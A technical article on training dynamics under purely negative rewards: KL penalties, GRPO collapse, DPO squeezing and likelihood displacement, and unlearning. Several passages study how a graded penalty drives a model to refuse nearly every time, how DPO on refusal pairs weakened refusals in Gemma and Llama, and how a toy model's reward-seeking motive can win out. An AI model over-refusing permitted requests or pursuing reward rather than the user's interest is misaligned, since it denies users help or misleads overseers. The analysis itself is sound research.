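The unequal-reward half of the argument applies when a penalty is graded. Suppose the reward is minus a classifier's score for harmful content, and the classifier gives one harmless reply 0.02 and another 0.01. With a β of 0.001, the target multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the second reply rather than the first by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

In the five-reply example, suppose the classifier scores A at 0.90, B, C and D at 0.02 each, and the refusal at 0.01, perhaps because a refusal contains little that could look harmful. The table shows the target for several values of β.

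| β | A (forbidden) | B | C | D | E (a refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.596 | 0.238 | 0.099 | 0.066 |
| 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.544 | 0.218 | 0.091 | 0.148 |
| 0.005 | under 0.001 | 0.434 | 0.173 | 0.072 | 0.320 |
| 0.002 | under 0.001 | 0.061 | 0.024 | 0.010 | 0.905 |
| 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.999 |

At a β of 0.1, the target is almost the conditioned reference model, because the gap of 0.88 between A and B is large compared with β and the gap of 0.01 between B and the refusal is small. Reducing β further has almost no benefit, since A is already almost gone, and it magnifies the small gap until the model refuses nearly every time. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the point at which two replies become equally likely, which for B and the refusal is a β of 0.01/ln 10, or about 0.0043. Below that value, the penalty meant to prohibit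 A instead rewards the reply that the classifier scores as least suspicious.

A flat penalty has no such threshold. If every score below 0.5 earned a reward of zero, the refusal would keep its probability of about 0.06 in all five rows. With a graded penalty, β must be well below the gap between forbidden and permitted replies and well above the gaps among the permitted ones. GRPO makes that range harder to find because its normalization can enlarge the small gaps.

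Dymetman notes that, under the same formula, if the reference model gives every reply a probability above zero, then so does the target for any positive β.

This is compatible with the analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues, because $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is positive for every finite reward but can be extremely small. In the last row of the table, D has a probability of about 0.00008, so it would appear roughly once in 13,000 replies. A has a probability of about $10^{-385}$, which is still above zero. Proving that no probability reaches zero doesn't show that a user will ever see the reply, so the guarantee is weak protection against the kind of collapse that matters in practice.

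### Targets that a model may be unable to represent

The derivation allowed the policy to be any distribution over replies. A language model has to build its distribution token by token, which makes conditioning harder than it looks. If $s$ is the text so far, the conditioned reference model picks the next token $v$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{cond}}(v \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)\; \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{permitted} \mid s, v)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{permitted} \mid s)}$$

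To match this optimum exactly, the trained model must compute at every token how likely the reference model would be to break the rule later in the reply.

For example, suppose the rule bans swearing, and the reference model begins half of its replies with "Honestly" and half with "Thanks". It swears in 80% of the "Honestly" replies and 10% of the "Thanks" replies. Removing the replies that swear leaves 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 of the original probability in the first group and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in the second, so the conditioned model begins with "Honestly" only 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 18% of the time. The ratio between the probabilities of any two complete permitted replies is unchanged, but a harmless opening is much rarer because it often led to swearing. Even perfect conditioning therefore changes features of the text that the trainer never penalized.

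According to Dymetman, for some simple rules, no model that writes token by token can match the conditioned distribution, and researchers suspect that a rule about the presence of a single word can be enough. The model must then follow some other policy, and a small β affects which one scores best. Suppose that $c$ is 1 and that a model can represent only two policies in the five-reply example. One always answers B. The other has the ideal proportions among the permitted replies but gives A once in a thousand times. With a β of 0.1, the varied policy has the higher objective, at −0.070 compared with −0.120. With a β of 0.001, the policy that always answers B has the higher objective, at −0.0012 compared with −0.0017, because the rare violation now lowers the objective more than the loss of all variety does.

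Dymetman demonstrates the effect in a model small enough for exact calculation. The model generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first token when it chooses the third. The conditioned distribution covers nine valid sequences and has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them.

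Dymetman correctly notes that the same restricted kind of model could have come much closer to the conditioned distribution, but one of the two alternatives he offers in support produced valid sequences only 39% of the time, compared with 35% before training. That policy is nearly useless for enforcing a prohibition. The collapse happened because the model had to obey the rule without access to its own first token. Modern language models can use all the preceding text, so the example probably exaggerates how much they would lose.

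Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, also regard the conditioned distribution as the right target and blame how training approximates it. Training minimizes the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which heavily penalizes a policy for putting probability where the target has little, but penalizes it much less for leaving out parts of the target. They argue that a policy can therefore concentrate on a few likely replies and neglect the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues answer that this familiar account applies to models too inflexible to fit the target, and that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the target whichever direction of the divergence it minimizes.

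The dispute is partly about how flexible language models are, but flexibility alone does not settle it. Dymetman repeated his calculation with a policy that sees both earlier tokens and can represent the conditioned distribution exactly. Gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed when β was small, but it collapsed much less when it started from the solution for a moderate β. Whether training found the optimum therefore depended on the path it took.

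### Without a KL penalty

At β = 0, only the flat reward remains, so every distribution over the permitted replies is optimal. The limit as β shrinks to zero is different, because for every positive β the conditioned reference model scores higher than any other policy without violations.

The preference is already weak when β is small but above zero. In the five-reply example, the conditioned model scores 0.51β higher than the policy that always answers B. When β is 0.001, the difference is about 0.0005, which is the average penalty for one violation in every 2,000 replies if $c$ is 1. The noise from sampling only a few replies can easily hide a difference this small, so a run with a very small β may behave much like a run with none, even though the two objectives have different solutions.

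Under a purely negative reward, all permitted replies tie for the highest reward, so a policy can be optimal and as varied as the reference model allows. Some researchers hold that maximizing expected reward inevitably causes collapse. Korbak and colleagues argue this for a reward with one best reply, which the optimal policy gives every time. They add that if several replies tie for the highest reward, the optimal policy uses only those. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the pressure toward collapse to expected reward itself, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. When all permitted replies tie, that pressure must arise while the policy is changing rather than from the location of the optimum, because narrow policies score no higher than broad ones.

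Nothing in the objective prevents collapse either. Kruszewski and colleagues write that at β = 0 "no safeguard remains to preserve diversity", and they point to several research groups that train this way. The reference model then matters only as the starting point, though its influence can last if training is short. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping a run once it reaches a certain KL distance from the original model. Infinitely many policies never give A, and which one a run reaches depends on which replies it samples and how each update redistributes their probability.

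## How on-policy training chooses among the permitted replies

On average, gradient updates favor permitted replies that were already likely, so a run can end far from the conditioned reference model.

### Why likely replies gain the most

Suppose again that each reply has its own logit. Per unit of learning rate, the exact gradient changes the logit of reply $y$ by $\pi(y)$ times its advantage. For a purely negative reward, whose average is $-c\,\pi(F)$, this gives

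$$\Delta z_y = \begin{cases} c\,\pi(F)\,\pi(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is permitted} \\ -c\,(1-\pi(F))\,\pi(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is forbidden} \end{cases}$$

All permitted replies have the same advantage, $c\,\pi(F)$, so the gradients for their logits differ only in the factor $\pi(y)$, which comes from the softmax. Changing the logit of a likely reply moves more probability than changing the logit of a rare one, so a gradient step changes the likely reply's logit more.

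In the five-reply example with a penalty of 1, a single step of size 1 raises B's logit by 0.15 and C's by 0.06 on average. These changes increase the ratio of B's probability to C's from 2.5 to $2.5\,e^{0.09}$, or about 2.74, whereas exact conditioning would have kept it at 2.5.

The same thing happens at every later step. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, considered two actions that tie for the highest reward while at least one other action earns less. It proved that the ratio of the likelier action's probability to the less likely one's keeps rising as long as training follows the exact gradient. The proof also covers a purely negative reward.

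The table shows the results for the example if training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. Training time is the sum of the step sizes.

| Probability of A | Training time | B | C | D | E (a refusal) | Ratio of B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (start) | 0 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 2.5 |
| 0.10 | about 9 | 0.688 | 0.137 | 0.048 | 0.027 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | about 64 | 0.894 | 0.064 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 14 |
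| 0.001 | about 540 | 0.965 | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 42 |
| 0 (conditioned reference model) | – | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 2.5 |

C gains probability at first and then falls below its starting value, although the trainer never penalized it. The refusal also ends up rarer than it was before training, whereas exact conditioning would have doubled its probability. The logits of C and the refusal rise throughout, but B's logit rises so much faster that both replies end up less probable.

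The push toward B is proportional to $\pi(F)$, so it fades as violations disappear. A step of size 1 raises B's logit by 0.15 at the start of training and by about 0.001 at the last stage in the table. The ratio of B to C then grows roughly with the square root of training time, so doubling the ratio takes about four times as much training. In this idealized calculation the ratio never stops growing, so a trainer who keeps training to remove the last few violations also makes the policy narrower.

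### Steps that keep the ratio

The result depends on how training measures the size of a step. An ordinary gradient step raises expected reward the most among small steps of a fixed length in logits. If size is instead measured by the KL divergence between the old and new distributions, the best small step is the natural-gradient step. Measuring size this way cancels the factor $\pi(y)$, so each logit changes in proportion to its reply's advantage alone.

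In the example, a natural-gradient step of size 1 raises the logits of B, C, D and E by 0.5 each and lowers A's by 0.5. The ratio of B to C stays at 2.5, and A's probability falls to 0.269. The resulting distribution is exactly the target for a penalty equal to β. Further steps move the distribution through the targets for smaller and smaller values of β, even though the trainer applies no KL penalty.

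Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning–Creativity Trade-off*, model training this way and conclude that GRPO preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers, apart from sampling noise. Geodesic uses the ordinary gradient and concludes that the more likely answer gains relative probability. Both calculations are correct, and they disagree only because they assume different measures of distance. Developers of large models rarely compute natural gradients, so some version of the factor $\pi(y)$ probably affects their runs. Its strength is hard to predict because common optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter separately, and clipping limits how far any token's probability can usefully move on one batch.

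A KL penalty also pulls the ratios between replies back toward those of the reference model. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations, the logarithm of the ratio between two equally rewarded replies returns to its reference value at rate β. If β is 0.001, half of any deviation remains after a training time of about 690.

With ordinary gradient steps, the KL penalty's pull on each logit is also multiplied by the reply's probability, so it has little effect on replies that have become rare. In the table row where A has a probability of 0.01, the violation penalty raises the logarithm of the B-to-C ratio by about 0.008 per unit of training time, while a KL penalty with a β of 0.001 lowers it by about 0.0003. The KL penalty's effect becomes the stronger one only after violations have become much rarer, and it then needs thousands more steps of size 1 to undo the concentration. A run that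 stops soon after the violations stop will therefore end with a narrower distribution of replies than the one that is optimal under its objective.

### Whole replies and single choices

A real model has far more than five possible replies, and this affects how much the likely ones gain. Suppose B is a family of 300 differently worded replies with a probability of 0.001 each, and C is a family of 120 such replies. If every wording has its own logit, one step of size 1 raises each logit by 0.0005. Because these logits all rise equally, the ratio of B's total probability to C's stays at 2.5.

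However, a language model generates one token at a time. If every reply in the B family opens with "Sure" and every reply in the C family opens with "Well", the model gives these openings probabilities of 0.30 and 0.12. Their logits receive the same updates as those of B and C in the original example, so "Sure" becomes more likely relative to "Well".

The concentration should therefore be strongest where a few tokens have most of the probability, such as at the opening word, the choice of language, or the choice between answering and refusing, and weaker in the detailed wording that follows. Shared parameters make this difference less sharp, because similar replies tend to gain probability together and can behave like a single option even when their wording differs from the first token onward.

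### Which replies happen to be drawn

The exact gradient leaves out chance, and two procedures with the same expected gradient can respond to chance very differently.

With raw penalties, chance hardly matters in the example. Only samples of A change the model, and because A is the only forbidden reply, each of these updates points in the same direction as the exact gradient. Chance determines when the updates happen, but if the steps are small, they always move the model along the path in the table, toward B.

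Subtracting the group's average reward makes the outcome depend on which replies are sampled. The logit of a permitted reply rises by its advantage multiplied by its share of the group. Suppose a group of eight contains four copies of A, one of B and three of C. The advantages are −0.5 for A and +0.5 for the others, so B's logit rises by about 0.06 and C's by about 0.19, although the exact gradient would raise B's logit more.

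At the starting probabilities, C appears more often than B in about 13% of groups of eight. About 78% of groups contain no refusal, so they leave the refusal's logit unchanged. An early chance draw of C makes it more likely to appear in the next group, where the trainer reinforces it again.

Geodesic simulated this with three actions, the best two of which had the same reward and the same initial probability. The update compared each sample's reward with the average of the others in its group, which is equivalent to GRPO with one update per batch and no division by the standard deviation. Under the exact gradient, the best two actions would have stayed equally likely. The simulated runs all started from the same point but ended with very different mixtures. The differences were smaller with larger groups and a lower learning rate, because the updates were then closer to the exact gradient.

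Chance has its largest effect when the trainer gives permitted replies +1 and subtracts no baseline. Suppose training has already removed A and reached the conditioned reference model, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.06. Every sample now earns +1, so the expected gradient is zero, but each update still raises the sampled reply relative to the others. Sampling the refusal once, with a step of size 1, raises its probability from 0.06 to 0.20. If the run continues long enough, most of the probability will be on a single reply nearly all the time, and only the random draws determine which. Under raw penalties or group averages, the same policy would not change, because every penalty and every advantage would be zero.

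Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also attribute GRPO's loss of diversity to noise from small batches. In their model, the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, and it moves the policy at random among the correct answers until one or a few dominate. For a prohibition that the policy has learned to obey, this overstates the loss of diversity, because the noise term in the model does not depend on the advantages. Once groups stop containing violations, GRPO's reward term stops moving the policy, and the drift stops at whatever point it has reached.

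The choice of baseline therefore affects whether repeated runs favor the same reply. Raw penalties with small steps should produce much the same favorite each time, the permitted reply that the reference model already preferred. When the baseline is a group average and the groups are small, the favorite can differ between runs, so a trainer who looks at only one run may mistake a chance result of sampling for an effect of the prohibition.

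### The claim that collapse is inevitable

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes a stronger claim about the same dynamics. Its central theorem states that, under the exact gradient,

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\, a_i - p_j\, a_j$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage. An outcome here is whatever the reward depends on, such as a final answer, and many different replies may lead to it. If two outcomes earn the same reward, the right-hand side becomes the difference in their probabilities multiplied by their shared advantage, which is how B gained on C above. The paper concludes that a slightly more common outcome grows exponentially relative to the others until it has all the probability. It adds that this happens whatever the exploration strategy, regularization or optimization algorithm.

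The theorem is correct for ordinary gradient steps on a softmax, but the conclusion is too broad. Natural-gradient steps maximize the same expected reward but keep the probability ratio between equally good outcomes fixed, so the choice of algorithm matters. The paper's abstract describes log-ratios as changing in proportion to the difference in reward, and under that rule that ratio would never change.

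The growth is also slower than exponential when the best outcomes tie, because their shared advantage, the gap between their reward and the average, shrinks as the policy improves. In the five-reply example, B's lead over C only tripled while training time increased more than eightfold.

A KL penalty adds a term to the equation, and with a flat reward the optimum is then the conditioned reference model rather than a single outcome. The calculation above showed that this term is weak when β is small, so the paper's warning about relying on it in practice is reasonable.

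Their experiments do show strong concentration. In one, an agent moves through a grid with two end points that give equal rewards. Thirty-five paths lead to one end point and seven to the other. GRPO found both early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of its samples reached the one with more paths, despite an entropy bonus. If each path had its own logit and all paths started equally likely, the exact gradient would have kept the odds at five to one. But the agent chooses one move at a time, and at each square shared by paths to both end points, moves toward the one with more paths were already more common.

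The paper also tests Gemma-3 4B, a small language model from Google, on three kinds of problems with several valid answers: finding causal graphs that fit a set of observations, block structures that match a view from above, and logical formulas that agree with given inputs and outputs. Every valid answer earned 1 and every other answer 0, which is the same, apart from a constant, as only penalizing invalid answers. After GRPO with a KL penalty, samples from the model recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the block structures and 10% of the formulas. A version that divides each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group recovered 44%, 90% and 61%.

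The large difference between the two methods supports the idea that reinforcing answers in proportion to their frequency keeps coverage low. The results include no figures for the model before training, so they do not show how much variety GRPO removed. Gemma may have given only a few of the valid answers to begin with. The paper's drug-discovery experiment is less relevant to prohibitions because its rewards rank molecules by quality.

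### Traits that do not affect the reward

A trainer usually cares more about how often replies show certain traits, such as politeness, evasiveness or the use of lists, than about any single reply. A trait can become more or less common even if the reward never depends on it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for this problem. The framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, so researchers can test explanations they have so far mostly debated in words. The authors checked it on several training pipelines and models.

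Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a separate formula for the same question, and it turned out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s(y)$ measure how strongly a reply shows the trait, and let $\omega(y)$ be the reply's probability after an update divided by its probability before it. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

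$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s]$$

The covariance is positive if replies with the trait tend to gain probability. The other term covers traits whose score for a given reply can change, such as a pattern in the model's internal activations. This term is zero for a trait visible in the text, because the same text has the same trait whichever version of the model wrote it.

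A purely negative reward produces this covariance in two ways. First, the trait can be more or less common in forbidden replies than in permitted ones. If training moves a total probability of δ out of the forbidden set, the trait's average level changes by δ times the difference between its average level in permitted replies and its average level in forbidden ones. Second, training can change the relative probabilities of replies within the permitted set, or within the forbidden set if violations remain.

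The refusal in the five-reply example shows both effects. Exact-gradient training that lowers A from 0.50 to 0.01 moves a probability of 0.49 into the permitted set, where refusals originally made up 6% of replies. If the permitted replies shared this probability in proportion to their original rates, the refusal rate would rise from 3.0% to 5.9%. But exact-gradient training also concentrates probability on B, which takes away 4.8 percentage points and leaves a refusal rate of 1.1%. Natural-gradient steps would keep the proportional split, so the same penalty would raise the refusal rate instead of lowering it.

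Soubki and colleagues tested the association effect on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included another person's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The share of correct suggestions varied across runs, from 10% to 90%. After 100 updates, models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation.

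The model was not rewarded for following the suggestions themselves, but following them increased its reward in training because a suggestion that is right half the time is more accurate than a random guess among four options. The same could happen under a prohibition. If violations are less common in replies that open with a disclaimer, penalizing violations will also make disclaimers more common, whether or not they prevent violations.

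The formula closely matched the measured changes in all these runs. Since it is an identity, this agreement mainly shows that a modest number of samples is enough to estimate it. The formula can account for an update only afterwards, because calculating ω requires the updated model.

Some traits don't show in the training replies. Geodesic extended its toy model to include two motives for completing a task, helping the user and getting a high reward. Both produce the same behavior in training, so they earn the same reward, and whichever is more common at the start comes to dominate. The runs differed only in new situations, where the two motives led to different actions. Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

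### Sixty runs from one starting point

One experiment gives some idea of how far apart training runs can drift when nothing outside the model fixes the goal. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO on 2,400 prompts, mostly questions about the model itself and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model had to give itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria for choosing it. Zhong ran this 60 times, 30 with each of two wordings of the reward request. All runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

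No two runs produced quite the same result. Some models spoke of bliss or love for the universe, one type became a party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, the trained models gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China". Many claimed to have feelings or be conscious, though Zhong found that many also tended to answer "yes" to any question.

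The runs within each group of 30 differed only in their random seed, so the experiment is good evidence that small early differences can grow into large ones. It is weaker evidence about prohibitions. Zhong calls it mostly a toy project and did not test most design choices separately. No run penalized a forbidden behavior, and the source of the reward changed along with the model. A model that had begun to drift toward a persona could also begin to rate that persona more highly, which would speed up the drift. A fixed penalty lacks this feedback and produces fewer updates as violations become rarer, so sixty runs under a prohibition would probably end much closer together.

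## Training on forbidden examples the model would rarely produce

The runs described so far penalized replies that the model had just produced. Trainers often penalize a fixed collection of unwanted text instead, such as the rejected replies in a preference dataset or documents that a model should forget. The model would almost never write many of these texts. Penalizing such unlikely text can lower the probability of nearly every reply except the one that was already most likely.

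### The squeezing effect

Suppose a dataset contains only reply E from the five-reply example, and the trainer takes one gradient step of size 1 to lower E's log-probability. The step lowers E's logit by 0.97 and raises each other reply's logit by that reply's probability, so A's logit rises by 0.50 and D's by only 0.05. The table shows the results of one step and of repeated steps.

| Penalties on E | A | B | C | D | E |
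|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.577 | 0.283 | 0.095 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.760 | 0.183 | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.926 | 0.060 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.00001 |

The first penalty lowers E's probability by 0.022, but A's rises by 0.077. The other 0.055 comes from B, C and D, which the trainer never penalized. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) named this the squeezing effect. Penalizing an unlikely reply moves probability from all the other replies to the one that was already most likely.

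A short calculation shows which replies lose. After a small step of size $s$ against reply $u$, the logit of every other reply $y$ has risen by $s\,\pi(y)$. The average change over all replies, weighted by their probabilities, is $s\left(\sum_v \pi(v)^2 - \pi(u)\right)$. A reply gains probability only if its logit rose by more than this average, which means

$$\pi(y) > \sum_v \pi(v)^2 - \pi(u)$$

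In the example, the sum of squares is 0.358. Penalizing E puts the threshold at 0.328, so only A, the one reply above it, gains probability. Penalizing C puts the threshold at 0.238, so B gains as well. Penalizing A makes the threshold negative, so every other reply gains. Squeezing is therefore strongest when the penalized reply is rare and another reply dominates. If all five replies were equally likely, the other four would gain equally.

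On-policy training with raw penalties would make the same updates if E were the only forbidden reply, because only samples of E would change the model. But it would take 33 samples on average to produce the first E, and about 12,500 more after the fourth to produce the fifth. A trainer with a dataset can apply all five penalties in a row, and each one lowers E's logit by nearly 1 however rare E has become.

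The most likely output, which gains probability, may itself be unacceptable. If A is also a violation but the dataset omits it, penalizing E makes violations more common.

A language model applies the softmax to one token at a time, so squeezing happens at each position in a reply. Text by another author usually contains some tokens that were very unlikely under the model in their context, and a penalty on the whole text lowers the probability of all of them. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument to whole sequences in reinforcement learning. On-policy samples are not entirely safe either, because about five tokens in a 500-token reply come from the least likely 1% of the model's probability at their position.

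### Squeezing in preference training

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in DPO, which pushes up the probability of a preferred reply and pushes down that of a rejected one. They trained four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. The training data were 5,000 examples each from the preference datasets Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. During training, they used 500 of the prompts to track the log-probabilities of many kinds of text, including paraphrases of both replies, answers to other questions and random strings of words.

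The gap between preferred and rejected replies widened, as DPO is designed to make it do. But the preferred replies became less likely after an initial rise, and so did the paraphrases and unrelated texts. To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland looked up the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred reply and added up the log-probabilities of those tokens. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. Ordinary supervised training had raised the preferred replies by less, from −130 to −90.

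The rise is good evidence that the model's predictions became more concentrated, but weaker evidence about what the model would write. Each top token is the model's most likely next token at one position in a reply it didn't write, so together the top tokens may not form a sentence. The top token at a position can also change during training. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration could explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

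*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. The log-probability of preferred replies fell by 11.90 nats and that of rejected replies fell by 26.35, while the top-token total rose by 5.85. The paper's remedy is to weaken the downward push on rejected replies that have already become very unlikely.

Ren and Sutherland tested the cause more directly in a second experiment. If squeezing comes from penalizing unlikely text, making the rejected replies likely before DPO should reduce it. They first trained Qwen1.5-1.8B to imitate both the preferred and the rejected replies, then ran DPO as usual. Other replies lost probability more slowly than in the standard procedure, and the top-token total ended lower.

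Before DPO, the model that had imitated rejected replies was slightly worse than the standard one, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% of those judged by Claude 3 Haiku. This supports the squeezing explanation, although the additional replies also made the training data more varied, which could account for part of the improvement.

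### Why a preferred reply can lose probability

DPO's objective depends only on the ratio between the two replies' probabilities. If the preferred reply falls from 0.50 to 0.25 and the rejected one from 0.10 to 0.01, the ratio improves from 5 to 25, while 0.34 of the probability moves to other replies. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the preferred reply's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the replies that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

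They reject squeezing as a full explanation. Suppose a trainer prefers B to E in the five-reply example. Pushing B up raises its logit by 0.70 and lowers every other logit by that reply's probability. Pushing E down lowers its logit by 0.97 and raises every other logit by that reply's probability. The two effects cancel for A, C and D, so only B's logit, which rises by 1, and E's, which falls by 1, change. After one step, B has a probability of 0.55, up from 0.30, and A has fallen to 0.33.

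Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred reply never loses probability in the simplified setting that Ren and Sutherland analyzed, where replies are single tokens and the network's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed.

The proof covers replies that compete in the same softmax. Two long replies diverge after their first few tokens, and the upward and downward pushes then act at different positions and need not cancel. Squeezing may therefore still contribute to the losses that Ren and Sutherland measured. The objection also does not apply to a purely negative loss, which has no preferred reply to counteract the squeeze.

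### Similar representations

The explanation by Razin and colleagues depends on how a network computes its logits. The network turns the preceding text into a vector, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W_v$. The token's logit is the inner product $W_v \cdot h$, so it is high when the two vectors point in similar directions.

A DPO step with preferred token $y^+$ and rejected token $y^-$ moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, which changes the logit of any token $z$ in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$. If the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels in the subtraction. Moving $h$ in the remaining direction may raise the logit of an unrelated token, or even one with the opposite meaning.

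For example, suppose a model answers a question with "No", "Yes" or "Never", and each word's unembedding has only two numbers, the first measuring denial and the second plainness. A trainer prefers "No" to "Never", so $h$ moves in the direction (2, 1) − (2, −1) = (0, 2). The denial that the two words share cancels out. The table shows one step of size 1 in which only $h$ changes.

| Token | Unembedding | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
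|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (2, 1) | 0.85 | +2 | 0.49 |
| Yes | (−2, 2) | 0.12 | +4 | 0.51 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, −1) | 0.03 | −2 | 0.0003 |

The preferred answer is now far more likely than the rejected one, as the trainer wanted, but the model outputs "Yes" more often than "No".

Penalizing "Never" without a preferred reply makes this worse. The same calculation then gives "Yes" a probability of 0.88, because the step moves $h$ away from denial as well as toward plainness. Squeezing alone would have favored "No", which was the most likely reply before the step. Whether a reply gains from a penalty therefore depends on its similarity to the penalized reply as well as its prior probability.

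Real models show the same reversal. Razin and colleagues trained three of them on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one prompt per run and single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Some displacement was harmless, as when a Llama model trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved much of its probability to other spellings of "yes".

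*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that DPO lowered the probability of preferred replies for a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one dataset but raised it for a 7-billion-parameter model on another. It listed limited model capacity and overly similar preferred and rejected replies as conditions for displacement. The Llama result shows that displacement can happen in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single example, so limited capacity is not required.

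For longer replies, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred reply, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected reply, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two replies similarly. The researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a set's scores, the more the probability of the preferred replies fell, and in sets with low scores it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict these drops, so a model can represent two texts similarly even when they share little wording.

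### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They gave unsafe prompts to Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of them, and sampled two replies per prompt from each model. They ranked refusals above harmful answers and, when both replies were of the same kind, used a separate reward model to pick the better one.

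DPO on these pairs reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates also fell on prompts outside the training set. For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so training pushed down one refusal while pushing up another that the model represented in nearly the same way, and the probability shifted to answers that complied.

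When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, refusal rates rose instead. Training only on pairs of two harmful answers caused the same problem as training only on pairs of two refusals.

The models themselves generated the rejected replies in this experiment before training, so these replies were not rare for them. Displacement can therefore be severe even when the squeezing argument gives little reason to expect it. When training is meant to prohibit a behavior, penalizing a badly worded refusal can weaken refusals in general. Razin and colleagues do not claim that this always happens, and they note that developers have used DPO successfully in many models.

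### A milder form in on-policy training

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a weaker version of likelihood displacement in GRPO. In this version, which they call lazy likelihood displacement, correct answers gain very little probability or lose some. They sampled eight replies to each mathematics problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong replies. For each of these problems, they applied one GRPO update to the original model and measured how much the log-probability of the correct replies changed. They then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero.

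With the penalties, the probability of many correct replies barely rose, and in one of the three models, DeepSeek-1.5B, it fell for a sizable share of them. Without the penalties, the gains were often several times as large. The problems with the smallest gains tended to have wrong replies that were nearly right, such as a sound derivation with a late error or a correct answer in the wrong format. GRPO penalizes every token of such a reply equally, including the steps it shares with correct replies.

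If each reply had its own logit, penalizing wrong answers would on average make right answers more likely as a group. The small gains therefore suggest that shared representations affect the result, as in the DPO experiments.

The damage was limited, and for some problems the correct replies gained more with the penalties than without them. Over a full training run, Deng and colleagues found that removing the penalties from GRPO lowered average performance by 1.3%. Reducing the penalty on the tokens that most harmed correct replies instead improved results.

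### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning aims to remove particular content, such as private facts or copyrighted text, from a trained model. It is the clearest case of purely negative training because the trainer often has only a list of texts to forget, called the forget set, and no replacement texts.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, minimizes $\log \pi(y)$ for each text in the forget set, a loss with no lower bound. Lowering a text's probability from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-20}$ makes no difference to any user, but it improves the loss by as much as lowering it from 1 to $10^{-10}$.

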